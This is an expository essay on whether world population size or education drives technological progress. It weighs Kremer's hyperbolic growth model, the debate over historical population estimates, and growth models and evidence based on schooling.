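### Five regions cut off by the sea

When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors. Kremer's model therefore predicts that the larger regions were more advanced and more densely populated by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

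The regions' levels of technology followed the same order as their initial populations. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island's population died out about four thousand years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that, if technology were independent of initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

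He also used the model to calculate population densities for 1500. He chose the research productivity that made the model match the Old World's actual density, then applied the same value to the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (chosen to match) |
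| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly gives Australia and Tasmania similar population densities, although Australia is more than a hundred times larger. Neither had enough people for the feedback to become noticeable. But the model's density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density. Kremer suggests that he may have started the model with too few people in 10,000 BCE, or that sub-Saharan Africa had too little contact with the rest of the Old World to count as part of it.

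More seriously, the calculation requires research productivity more than six times what the regression suggests, and that value puts the Old World just short of a singularity in 1500. If productivity were 1 percent higher, the equation would make the Old World's population infinite before 1492. Because the formula is so sensitive, matching one region's density is easy and provides little evidence about the others.

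The ranking is better evidence than the densities because it does not depend on these details. But it has only five cases, and the regions differed in more than their number of inventors. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have led to more farming and more people even if population had no effect on invention. Tasmania supports the idea that population matters, but mainly by showing that a small, isolated group of a few thousand people can lose skills. This does not show that growing from one billion people to two billion doubles the rate of progress.

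### Two equations for a connected world

Korotayev, sometimes with Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, turned the same feedback into simpler pairs of equations. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, uses

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N

dK/dt = cNK

N is population, K is the level of technology, and bK is the number of people the Earth can support at that level. Population grows while it is below bK, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If population adjusts quickly, N stays close to bK, and the two equations give the familiar hyperbola.

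Korotayev reports that the model accounts for 99.78 percent of the variation in world population from 1650 to 1962, 99.66 percent from 500 BCE and 96.2 percent from about 25,000 BCE. He started each simulation from the population estimate for its first year and chose c to minimize the errors, so these figures measure how well the curve fits data he had already used to set it.

The constant c also changes. Its best-fitting value is 0.32 for 10,000 to 500 BCE and 0.041 for the period after 500 BCE. Since c is the rate at which each person adds to technology, people before 500 BCE would have been nearly eight times as inventive as those who came later. Korotayev sees the change as evidence that the world became much more integrated in the first millennium BCE. But better connections should spread ideas further, which would raise c rather than lower it.

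Very high percentages are also easier to achieve than they sound. Population was so much larger in the 20th century than before that a curve explains most of the variation if it gets the last few points right. Korotayev and Malkov, for example, fit two curves to world population from 1 to 1973 CE. A simple hyperbola with a singularity in 2014 explains 99.91 percent of the variation, and a hyperbola with a squared denominator and a singularity in 2065 explains 99.63 percent. The first fits better, but by less than a third of a percentage point, even though the two dates are 51 years apart.

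Their later pair of equations replaces technology, which nobody has measured over such a period, with something that historians have at least tried to estimate:

dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

S is surplus, the income per head above what is needed to keep population constant, which is estimated at 440 dollars a year in 1990 prices. Population and surplus each grow faster when the other is larger. A simulation that starts in year 1 with 231 million people and a surplus of about 4 dollars accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in population up to 1973. Dividing one equation by the other shows that population and surplus should rise together in a fixed proportion, and in the data population rose by about one million for each additional dollar of surplus.

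The first of these equations stops holding when people become richer. Up to 1973, population growth rose almost in step with surplus. Once average world income passed about 3,000 dollars, the relationship disappeared, and at higher incomes it reversed. Korotayev and Malkov limit their model to the period before this change in fertility, which also ends the acceleration in Kremer's full model.

Historians objected to all these models on different grounds, arguing that the world was not one society. In Korotayev's example, four isolated populations of equal size have four times as many inventors as one, but each benefits only from its own inventions, so progress is no faster than in a single population. He answers that this does not describe the last two thousand years, because by the first century more than 90 percent of people lived in a connected belt from the Mediterranean to East Asia,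 across which ironworking had spread within a few centuries. This is a reasonable defence of treating most of humanity as one population, at least for inventions that travelled.

### How much of the record is guesswork?

All these tests depend on population estimates for periods long before anyone took a census. Kremer's main source for 10,000 BCE to 1900 was Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries.

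McEvedy and Jones wrote that there was really nothing on which to base any calculation for north-west Africa before the 19th century, but they still gave figures for it. Their only quantitative sources for Burma were a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their estimates go back to 400 BCE. For 35 percent of countries they assumed the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. Guinnane also finds suspiciously regular increases, such as 250,000 additional Austrians every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.

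McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from the number of people they thought its kind of economy could support. These estimates assume that technology determines population, so they aren't independent evidence that it did. Their agreement with other estimates adds little support, because McEvedy and Jones chose their world totals partly to agree with earlier ones. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose data Korotayev and Malkov use, relied heavily on their *Atlas* for the period before 1500.

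Kremer argued that measurement error works against his model. If the estimate for one year is too low, population appears to grow faster afterwards, so a low population goes with high growth, the opposite of what he found. This is correct for random errors, but Guinnane shows that the errors in the population estimates come from rounding rules and shared assumptions.

The figure for the year 1 shows how much this can matter. Kremer's data put the population then at 170 million, which implies average growth of 0.037 percent a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.073 percent over the next sixteen hundred, so the growth rate appears to have doubled long before industry. But the demographer John Durand, whose estimates Kremer includes in his appendix, put the population in the year 1 at 300 million. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, growth was 0.043 percent a year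 before the year 1 and 0.037 percent after it, so it did not accelerate. McEvedy and Jones defended their lower figure partly because it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes" population growth.

Population growth has accelerated since the end of the last ice age. There were a few million people then and about a billion in 1800, and growth since 1800 has been far faster than any plausible average for earlier times. The early figures are too poor to show whether the acceleration was steady.

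### One smooth curve or several jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tested whether the acceleration was steady by estimating B from population data that end in 1700, before most of the industrial acceleration. He found a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Giving long intervals more weight produced clearer evidence of acceleration, but most of that evidence came from a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

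Part of Garfinkel's disagreement with Kremer, who found a significant relationship between population and growth well before industrialization, comes from the data Kremer used. They begin a million years ago and cover both the very slow growth of foragers and the faster growth of farmers. A jump between the two would produce a positive slope even if growth was steady before and after it. Garfinkel gives a similar example in which a population does not grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2 percent a year. Fitting the equation to the whole series gives a value of B well above zero, although neither period contains any feedback from population to growth.

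In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that the world economy had passed through a few growth modes, each roughly exponential and much faster than the one before, as foraging gave way to farming and farming to industry. In Hanson's account, unlike Kremer's, the population can multiply many times within a mode without raising the growth rate, so having more inventors is not enough to speed up progress.

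The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, preferred a model of continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation. He argued that a model with three separate exponentials should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more numbers to adjust. Yet it fits badly after 1500, the period with the best data, because growth rose over several centuries. Garfinkel answered that the transition to industry could have taken several centuries. He added that maize and potatoes from the Americas had also increased population in the Old World, a single event that is weak evidence of a long-term trend.

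Christiano also argued from the size of early populations. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700 and had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times in those ten thousand years. It cannot have grown nearly that much, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 could be wrong by this much, so we can't use this argument to tell which of the two histories is right.

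In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested B against the wrong number. Kremer's model requires B to be about 1, but any value above zero gives a singularity date. Garfinkel agreed that whether B exceeds zero is the more important question. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for world output rather than population.

Roodman is right about the mathematics, but the reply weakens any forecast, because a smaller B moves the singularity further away. At 2 percent growth, Roodman's own estimate of B puts the singularity 91 years away, while a B of 0.1 would put it 500 years away. Garfinkel's range includes zero, and if B is zero, there is no singularity date. Garfinkel's result does not rule out hyperbolic growth before 1700, but the data from that period do not establish it either.

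Roodman's other objection was about how to compare the models. A wrong curve usually leaves a pattern in the errors, such as many points in a row above the line. Kremer had checked for such patterns, with mixed results. His main regressions score 1.10 and 0.84 on a standard measure where 2 means that successive errors are unrelated, which suggests that his are related. He thought a break around 200 BCE might be responsible. He also found a break in 1800 when he ended the data in 1960, but not when he included the later years. Yakovenko, using more recent data, puts the break around 1700.

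Archaeologists also estimate early populations by counting the charcoal and other remains dated to each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. In the studies that Garfinkel reviewed, a region's population often rose sharply around when intensive farming began, then levelled off or fell. Someone who had worked with him re-examined Kremer's argument with such data in a master's thesis, and found a few jumps, long periods of stagnation and no clear link between population and growth until the last few hundred years. In China, population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. The thesis writer warned that much of the work was rushed.

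Another study of this kind poses a problem for both Kremer and Hanson. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom*, researchers dated charcoal from hunter-gatherer sites in Wyoming and Colorado and found long-term population growth of 0.041 percent a year, about the same as among European farmers at the time. They suggested that climate or biology, rather than how people obtained food, limited growth for most of the last 12,000 years. If so, population was a poor measure of technology even before the demographic transition. But Christiano distrusted the method because people who change how they live may also leave different amounts of charcoal and rubbish. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data could not help choose between the two histories.

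Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written after this exchange, still judged accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. That seems fair for the whole record, which includes the last three centuries, but the evidence for a smooth hyperbola in the millennia before them is weak, and several jumps would explain the data at least as well.

Growth could still become much faster in future even if it comes in jumps rather than along a smooth curve. Hanson wrote that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century", and he inferred from the earlier jumps that the next growth mode might double the economy in days or weeks. Roodman pointed out that another jump could then follow within days, which would lead back to something like a singularity. Such a forecast is very uncertain because it rests on only two earlier jumps, and it does not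 depend on how many people are alive.

### Is the explanation circular?

In *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, the physicist Ron Nielsen (2016) accepts that population grew hyperbolically but argues that Kremer and Korotayev's explanation is circular, because it explains population by technology and technology by population. He also doubts that population was always close to the limit set by technology. The Earth may have been able to support far more people than were alive, and he thinks the main force behind population growth is simply procreation.

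The charge of circularity is mistaken. Two things can each increase the other, as a loan and its interest do, and the equations describe the result. Kremer's assumptions about technology and population each make sense on their own, and they produce a hyperbola only when combined. Procreation alone cannot explain the hyperbola, because if each person has the same number of surviving children on average, the population grows exponentially. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise, so something must increase births or reduce deaths as the population gets larger.

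Nielsen makes a stronger point when he asks for evidence that technology limited population. A good fit to the population curve is not enough, because other mechanisms can produce the same curve. Independent evidence would have to show that population growth followed improvements in technique, which requires measuring technology separately from population.

Nielsen also asks whether people will stop inventing when population stops growing. Kremer's model doesn't imply this, because a constant population continues to produce ideas. Nielsen's underlying point is that the number of useful ideas need not be proportional to the number of people. In Kremer's equation, anything that changes how inventive people are, including their institutions, affects g, each person's research productivity. Kremer accepted that differences in g can matter more than population in comparisons between countries or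 over short periods, but he left them out because he expected them to average out over very long periods.

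## How could education drive technology independently of population size?

Kremer expected differences in inventiveness to average out over time, but schooling has been rising in the industrial countries for about two centuries. If schooling makes people better at inventing, or at using what others have invented, technology can improve faster without population growth.

### Schooling and the spread of new methods

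Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt productive new methods earlier than their neighbours. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argued that schooling helped these farmers understand farm journals and government advice, and tell promising ideas from unpromising ones. It was prudent for a farmer with little schooling to wait until better-educated friends had tried a method successfully. Nelson and Phelps accepted that family background might explain part of the pattern, because prosperous and progressive families could afford more schooling.

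Their model has two levels of technology. T is the level that would be in use if everyone adopted new methods at once, and A is the level actually in use. T grows at a constant rate, m, for reasons outside the model, while A catches up at a speed that depends on average education, h:

dA/dt = c(h) × (T − A)

The function c(h) rises with education. When A is far behind, it grows faster than T and the gap narrows. The narrower gap slows A down until both grow at the rate m. From then on, the gap as a share of the technology in use is constant:

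(T − A)/A = m/c(h)

Suppose that T grows by 2 percent a year and c is 0.04. The gap settles at 0.5, so people use two thirds of the available technology. If better schooling doubles c to 0.08, the gap shrinks to 0.25 and people use 80 percent of what is available. Growth in the technology they use speeds up while the gap shrinks, then returns to 2 percent a year, leaving its level 20 percent higher than it would have been.

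In this model, schooling raises output only while technology is changing, and raises it more when technology changes faster. If T stood still, even poorly educated people would eventually catch up with it. Economists had usually assumed, by contrast, that educated workers produce more even if technology never changes.

Population does not appear in these equations, so a small, well-educated country can use better technology than a large, poorly educated one. But the model takes the supply of new methods as given, and the world as a whole can only get new methods by inventing them.

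### Skilled people as the source of ideas

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained where the new methods come from. He separated human capital from labour, which he measured by counting people. In his model only human capital produces new designs:

dA/dt = δHA

Here A is the number of existing designs, H is the total human capital of the people doing research, and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δH.

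Extra workers without human capital do not affect this rate. They make each new design more profitable, which should attract skilled people into research, but they also raise what skilled people can earn in manufacturing. These effects cancel exactly, so skilled people do not move between research and manufacturing. Romer warned that this result depends on his choice of equations, and that with slightly different ones extra labour could speed up or slow growth. He concluded that human capital is a better measure of an economy's scale than population. A huge home market like China's or India's was therefore no substitute for trade with the rest of the world, and a country with too little human capital might not grow at all.

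Population still matters indirectly, because H is a total. If two countries have the same schooling per person, the one with twice as many people has twice the human capital. Romer calculated that two identical economies would grow faster if they merged. Adding only unskilled people, however, would not raise growth in his model.

The equation also implies that doubling H permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, found no sign of this. The share of American workers in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. The share of adults who had finished high school rose from less than a quarter in 1940 to more than 80 percent in 1993. Yet income per head kept growing at close to its 125-year average of 1.8 percent a year.

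The prediction fails because the exponent on A is 1. With that exponent, existing knowledge helps research just enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. Romer called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and chose the exponent partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

### Fewer children, longer schooling

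Neither model explains why people started to spend so much time in school. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, offered an answer as part of a unified growth theory, which uses a single model for Malthusian stagnation, the escape from it and modern growth. They built on the work of the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn everything they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations, but when methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date and the ability to judge new methods becomes valuable. Faster technical change therefore raises the return to schooling.

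Parents in the model choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one, and both take time. Once a family's income is safely above subsistence, the parents spend a fixed share of their time on children:

children per parent = share of time spent on children / time needed per child

If parents spend 30 percent of their time on children and a child without schooling takes 15 percent of a parent's time, each parent has two children. Each child in the model has only one parent, so the population doubles each generation. If schooling doubles the time each child takes, each parent has one child and the population stops growing.

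Parents provide schooling only when technical progress exceeds a certain rate, and they provide more when progress is faster. The rate of progress rises with both the average level of education and the size of the population. For thousands of years the population grows slowly and progress speeds up slightly, but nobody goes to school. Eventually the rate of progress crosses the threshold, and schooling and progress begin to reinforce each other.

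At first, population growth also speeds up, because better technology lets poor families support more children. Once families are above subsistence, higher income no longer leads them to have more children, and parents switch to fewer children with more schooling. In Kremer's full model, people have fewer children because they are richer, whereas in Galor and Weil's the cause is faster technological change, so slower population growth can be a sign of faster progress.

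The English record fits this sequence. Galor and Weil report that average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born at the start of the 19th century to 5.2 years for those born in the 1850s and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. In England, annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the 20th century. Women's rising wages could also have reduced births, so the timing does not establish the cause. India's green revolution provides more direct evidence, because new farming technology raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled.

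Even here, progress still depends partly on population. Population growth starts the process, and if the population later shrinks, education and progress decline too. Galor and Weil considered a version in which the return to schooling depends on the level of technology instead of its rate of change. In that version, an economy with a constant population would also eventually take off. They preferred their own version because the alternative requires new technology to have favoured skilled workers throughout history, and parts of the Industrial Revolution did the opposite. They also noted that their account does not fully apply to countries developing today, which can import existing technology.

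### A growth formula for research effort

A more general idea production function includes both headcount and education. It has the same form as Kremer's, but uses research effort, R, instead of population:

dA/dt = θR^λ A^φ

R = headcount × research share × effectiveness

The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. As in Kremer's version, one exponent (here λ) applies to the research input and the other (φ) to existing ideas. Romer's equation is the case in which both exponents are 1. Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate:

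(dA/dt)/A = θR^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, more research effort raises this rate and a larger stock of ideas lowers it. The rate is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at 1 − φ times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

growth rate of A = λ/(1−φ) × growth rate of R

If technology temporarily grows faster than this, the bottom of the fraction outpaces the top and growth slows again.

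The table shows an example in which λ/(1−φ) is one third. In the last column, population keeps growing, but the share of people in research and their effectiveness have levelled off.

| Annual growth | All three factors rising | Only headcount rising |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1% | 1% |
| Research share | 3% | 0% |
| Effectiveness | 0.5% | 0% |
| Research effort | 4.5% | 1% |
| Technology, in the long run | 1.5% | 0.33% |

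Technology growth slows gradually. A formula from Jones gives the time it takes to move halfway from the old rate to the new one. This takes about 20 years if λ is 1 and φ is −2, but about 80 years if both are one quarter, although λ/(1−φ) is one third in both cases. Two economies can therefore have the same long-run growth rate but grow very differently this century.

The earlier rise in research effort also permanently raises the level of technology, though not its growth rate, which economists call a level effect. On a steady path, technology is proportional to R raised to the power λ/(1−φ), so doubling the research share once eventually makes technology about 26 percent better than it would otherwise have been.

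Jones uses a value of roughly one third for λ/(1−φ) in the United States. For single technologies, with λ set to 1, he reports values of 1 − φ from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Even for chips, manufacturers needed 18 times as much research effort at the end of a roughly fifty-year period as at the start to maintain the same rate of improvement. Kremer's estimates of the two exponents imply that λ/(1−φ) is 2, six times Jones's figure, largely because he treated population as the only source of growth in research.

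The share of workers doing research may have mattered long before modern laboratories. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones simulated history from 25,000 BCE, and the number of new ideas per year rose about 110,000-fold by the 20th century. Population accounted for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 came from paying inventors a larger share of output, which in his model draws the same share of workers into research. But he introduced changes in this share to make the simulation match the population record, so the factor of 245 may include other things that made people more inventive.

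With φ below 1, if research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, technology settles into exponential growth and the formula has no singularity date. For growth to be hyperbolic, better technology must make research effort grow faster, as it did when better farming produced more people. Schooling can provide similar feedback, but only while people keep getting more of it or learning more from it.

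### Where did American growth come from?

Jones's 2002 study used this kind of equation to break down growth in American output per hour from 1950 to 1993. Because ideas cross borders, he counted researchers in France, West Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. Their number grew by 4.8 percent a year, of which 1.2 points came from growth in the workforce and 3.6 from a rising share of workers in research. His later accounting, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, covers income per head since the 1950s and adds two sources of growth. Output per hour and income per head each grew by 2 percent a year over the periods studied.

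| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–1993 (points a year) | Income per head since the 1950s (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Better use of workers' talents | not included | 0.3 |
| More people in paid work | not included | 0.2 |
| Other | 0.08 | 0 |

Population growth accounts for about a sixth of the total in both versions. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) likewise attributes more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to schooling and the rising research share.

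The schooling row, however, measures how much more people produce with existing ideas when they have more education, not how much new technology they create. American adults gained about four years of education between 1950 and 1993, and Jones assumed that each year makes a worker about 7 percent more productive. He assumed that the quality of researchers had not changed, reasoning that research jobs have always required a certain level of education.

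The next two rows contain the evidence about technology. In these rows alone, the research share accounts for about three quarters of the growth in ideas in the 2002 study and about two thirds in the later one, and population accounts for the rest. Schools and universities presumably made much of the rise in the research share possible, but the accounting cannot show how much.

The division of growth between population and the research share is also uncertain. In the later version, Jones set λ/(1−φ) to one third, assumed workforce growth of 1 percent and assigned the remaining growth in ideas to the research share, which he described as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In 2002 he tried values of λ/(1−φ) from 0.05 to 0.33, and population's part of total growth ranged from 3 to 20 percent. Official statistics count fewer than 1 percent of workers as researchers, and Jones notes that they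 probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. If the true research share grew only half as fast as the measured one, population's part rises to 25 percent. Population accounts for a minority of growth in all of these cases.

If schooling and the research share have only level effects, growth should have slowed as those effects faded. Jones explains that both kept rising, so each temporary boost was followed by another and growth looked permanent. But neither can rise forever, and Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls such sources of growth "inherently temporary". In the United States, about 85 percent of young people finish high school and about one third finish four-year college, and both proportions have been roughly flat since the 1990s.

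However, if 1 percent of workers do research and that share grows by 3 percent a year, it takes 78 years to reach 10 percent. The ceiling matters in the very long run, but a forecast for the next few decades depends more on how fast the share is rising now.

### Is there a limit to what people can learn?

Once the research share has stopped rising, population growth determines the long-run growth of technology if effectiveness also has a ceiling. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, using a model in which more efficient research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. They add that if existing knowledge makes new discoveries difficult enough, the economy may keep alternating between periods of high and low innovation.

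If effectiveness can grow without limit, research effort can keep growing without a growing population. For example, if effectiveness rises by 1.5 percent a year and population falls by 0.5 percent, research effort still grows by about 1 percent a year.

The disagreement comes down to one exponent. Let h be a person's skill, s the share of time spent learning and b a constant:

dh/dt = bsh^η

If η is below 1, each further percentage gain in skill takes more effort than the last, and the growth rate of skill falls towards zero. If skills also fade or go out of date, skill reaches a ceiling. If η is exactly 1, skill grows at the constant rate bs. With b at 0.1 and a fifth of people's time spent learning (s = 0.2), skill grows by 2 percent a year forever.

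Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, built his 1988 model on the second case. People learn quickly when young and slowly later, which looks like evidence that learning gets harder, but Lucas pointed out that older people also have less reason to learn because they have fewer years left to benefit. The economist Sherwin Rosen had shown in 1976 that an exponent of 1 is consistent with data on individual earnings. To extend the result beyond one lifetime, Lucas had to assume that each generation starts with skills in proportion to those its elders have reached. He defended this by describing learning as a social activity.

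Romer observes that each person has a limited number of years for learning and that their skills disappear at death, whereas a design outlives its inventor. This suggests a ceiling on what education can contribute. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years make that person about 2.7 times as productive as someone with no schooling, and the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive.

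Jones adds that an exponent of 1 would mean that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital learns twice as much per hour, and he finds essentially no evidence for this. An exponent of 1 would also mean that countries that spend more time on education grow permanently faster, and that growth sped up as schooling expanded in the 20th century, but neither happened.

Jones also objects that unlimited growth needs the exponent η to be exactly 1. That requirement matters less for a forecast than for a theory of the infinite future. If η is 0.9 and skill starts growing by 2 percent a year, it increases tenfold in about 130 years and is still growing by 1.6 percent a year at the end. The more important problem is the lack of evidence that η is close to 1 from one generation to the next.

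In Romer's account, an engineer today has the same human capital as one with equal schooling a century ago, and is more productive because the stock of ideas has grown. A defender of Lucas could reply that students now learn in a few years what took earlier researchers decades to discover, but the idea production function already includes this benefit through φ, and adding it to effectiveness would count it twice. Effectiveness could therefore grow without limit only if people kept getting better at learning or research for some other reason, so a ceiling is the more plausible assumption.

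In *The past and future of knowledge-based growth*, Strulik, Prettner and Fürnkranz-Prskawetz are more optimistic about growth without a rising population. Their model combines research and development with parents' choices about children and schooling. They argue that the link between population and productivity turned from positive to negative during the 20th century, which the published version calls the "population-productivity reversal". In their model, parents' shift towards fewer and better-educated children explains why productivity now grows quickly where population grows slowly or shrinks. If the next generation is 20 percent smaller but each member has 30 percent more human capital, total human capital rises by 4 percent.

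Rising human capital per person can offset a shrinking population for several generations, but to do so indefinitely it would have to grow without limit. If each generation is 20 percent smaller than the last, human capital per person must rise by 25 percent each generation to keep the total constant. After ten generations, each person would need more than nine times as much as at the start.

The negative correlation between population growth and income per head does not settle the matter either, because Jones shows that his own model also predicts it across countries. Countries all share the same ideas, but one with a fast-growing population must use more of its investment to equip the extra people, which lowers its income per head. Those extra people can still add to the world's supply of researchers.

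Jones justifies treating population differently from skill by comparing people with dividing cells. Both reproduce in proportion to their number, so exponential growth is natural for a population but not for learning. This explains why a population can keep growing at a constant rate, but not why that rate should stay above zero. In Galor and Weil's model, parents respond to faster progress by having fewer children, which is one reason the rate might not.

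If population, the research share and effectiveness all stop growing, technology takes eight times as long to double each time when λ is 1 and φ is −2. Technology that starts out growing by 1 percent a year would take about 230 years to double and almost 1,900 more to double again.

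## Does the evidence favour headcount or education?

Factories and steam power spread from Britain, although around 1800 China had roughly thirty times as many people and India more than fifteen times as many. If headcount alone drove technology, the most populous countries should have industrialised first. Size has brought no obvious advantage since then either. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, cites two analyses of data from after the Second World War, and neither found a systematic relation between a country's size and its income per head.

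The usual reply is that ideas cross borders. Britain in 1800 used paper, gunpowder and the compass from China and a number system from India, so it benefited from the inventions of far more people than lived there. On this view, the population that matters is everyone who can learn from one another. Modern versions of the theory likewise refer to the world's researchers instead of any one country's.

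This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory explain less. If the whole connected world shares the same ideas, headcount predicts the same technology everywhere. It cannot explain why the first cotton mills opened in England and not in China, or why some countries still use so little of the technology available to them. If ideas travel slowly, the countries with the most inventors should at least have had a head start, and China and India are again hard to explain. Comparing countries in contact with one another is therefore a poor test of the theory, which is why Kremer turned to regions cut off by the sea.

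The spread of ideas also depended on people who moved between countries. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, report that more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early 19th century, many of them engineers and mechanics. When the Risler brothers founded the first machine-building firm in southern Alsace, they hired an engineer from Manchester, and the firm went on to train French engineers. How much a country gains from the world's ideas depends partly on whether anyone there can use them, and for this education may matter more than population size.

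### Years in school and what pupils learn

Years in school, the simplest measure of education, explain surprisingly little of the difference in economic growth between countries. Pritchett (2001), in *Where Has All the Education Gone?*, found no association across countries between growth in workers' schooling and growth in output per worker. Many governments had greatly expanded their schools without the extra output economists expected.

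He also found that total factor productivity, the unexplained part of output, grew more slowly where schooling grew faster. This follows from the arithmetic and need not mean that education holds technology back. Suppose output per worker grows by 2 percent a year in two countries, but schooling increases only in the second, by enough that it should have added one percentage point to growth. Subtracting that expected contribution leaves productivity growth of 2 percent in the first country and 1 percent in the second.

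Pritchett offered three possible explanations. Bad institutions may have steered educated people into work that did not raise output, the supply of educated workers may have outgrown demand, or schools may have taught so little that extra years added no skills. His result is an average over countries with very different experiences. Errors in the schooling data would also hide a real effect, especially in a study of changes over time.

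The third explanation is the easiest to check, because pupils in many countries have taken international tests. *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2012) begins by comparing East Asia with Latin America. East Asia grew by 4.5 percent a year in the forty years after 1960, faster than any other region, although Latin America had started with higher incomes and more schooling. An economist who counted years in school might have expected Latin America to grow faster.

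To measure what pupils had learned, Hanushek and Woessmann combined twelve international tests from 1964 to 2003. The tests differed in difficulty and in which countries took part. Only the United States took part every time, and it also had its own national test, so they used American results to put the tests on a common level. They set the spread of scores by assuming that the differences among thirteen rich countries with stable school systems had not changed.

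They then compared scores in mathematics and science with growth in income per head in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. Income in 1960 and years of schooling together explained a quarter of the differences in growth. Adding test scores raised this to three quarters, and years of schooling no longer had a statistically significant effect. An increase of one standard deviation in scores, about the gap between the average pupil in Mexico and the average pupil in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was associated with roughly two percentage points more growth a year. Over forty years, that much extra growth would more than double a country's income per head compared with what it would otherwise have been.

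| Comparison | Extra growth for one standard deviation in scores (points a year) |
|---|---|
| All 50 countries | 2.0 |
| Only differences within world regions | 1.7 |
| Without the ten East Asian countries | 1.3 |
| Allowing for trade, property rights, birth rates and tropical location | about 1.25 |

The lower estimates are still large. But 50 countries are a small sample, and countries with good schools may also have good governments or cultures that favour both learning and growth. Hanushek and Woessmann tested for this in several ways, including by comparing the earnings of immigrants who went to school in the United States with those of immigrants who went to school in their home countries. These tests supported their result, but Hanushek and Woessmann accept that it is virtually impossible to establish causes convincingly from so few countries.

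Another weakness is that the tests measured pupils rather than the workers who produced the growth. Many pupils took the tests near the end of the period or after it, when growth might already have paid for better schools. But in the 25 countries with tests from before 1985, scores predicted growth from 1980 to 2000 even more strongly, which makes it unlikely that growth simply caused the higher scores.

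Hanushek and Woessmann's study is good evidence that years in school are a poor measure of education. It is weaker evidence that education creates new technology, because most of the countries were catching up with richer ones. Very high test scorers mattered more for growth in poor countries, which could copy existing methods, than in rich ones, which had to invent more of their own. Hanushek and Woessmann also say their data cannot easily separate temporary catch-up from permanently faster growth.

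Researchers have a similar dispute over the "demographic dividend", the boost to growth when falling birth rates leave a larger share of people at working age. According to Shin, Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues used data from 165 countries to argue that the boost comes from better education, not from the change in age structure. Rainer Kotschy and colleagues replied that it comes from both together. A later study of Chinese cities found that skills had become the stronger contributor to growth but still worked alongside the supply of working-age people.

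### Encyclopaedia readers and French industry

The education explanation has a historical puzzle too, as the headcount explanation does with China and India. Britain industrialised first with a poorly schooled population, and as late as 1855 only 11 percent of its children were enrolled in primary school. Scandinavia was fully literate by about 1800 but fell behind. If average education had determined which countries industrialised first, Scandinavia should have been ahead of Britain.

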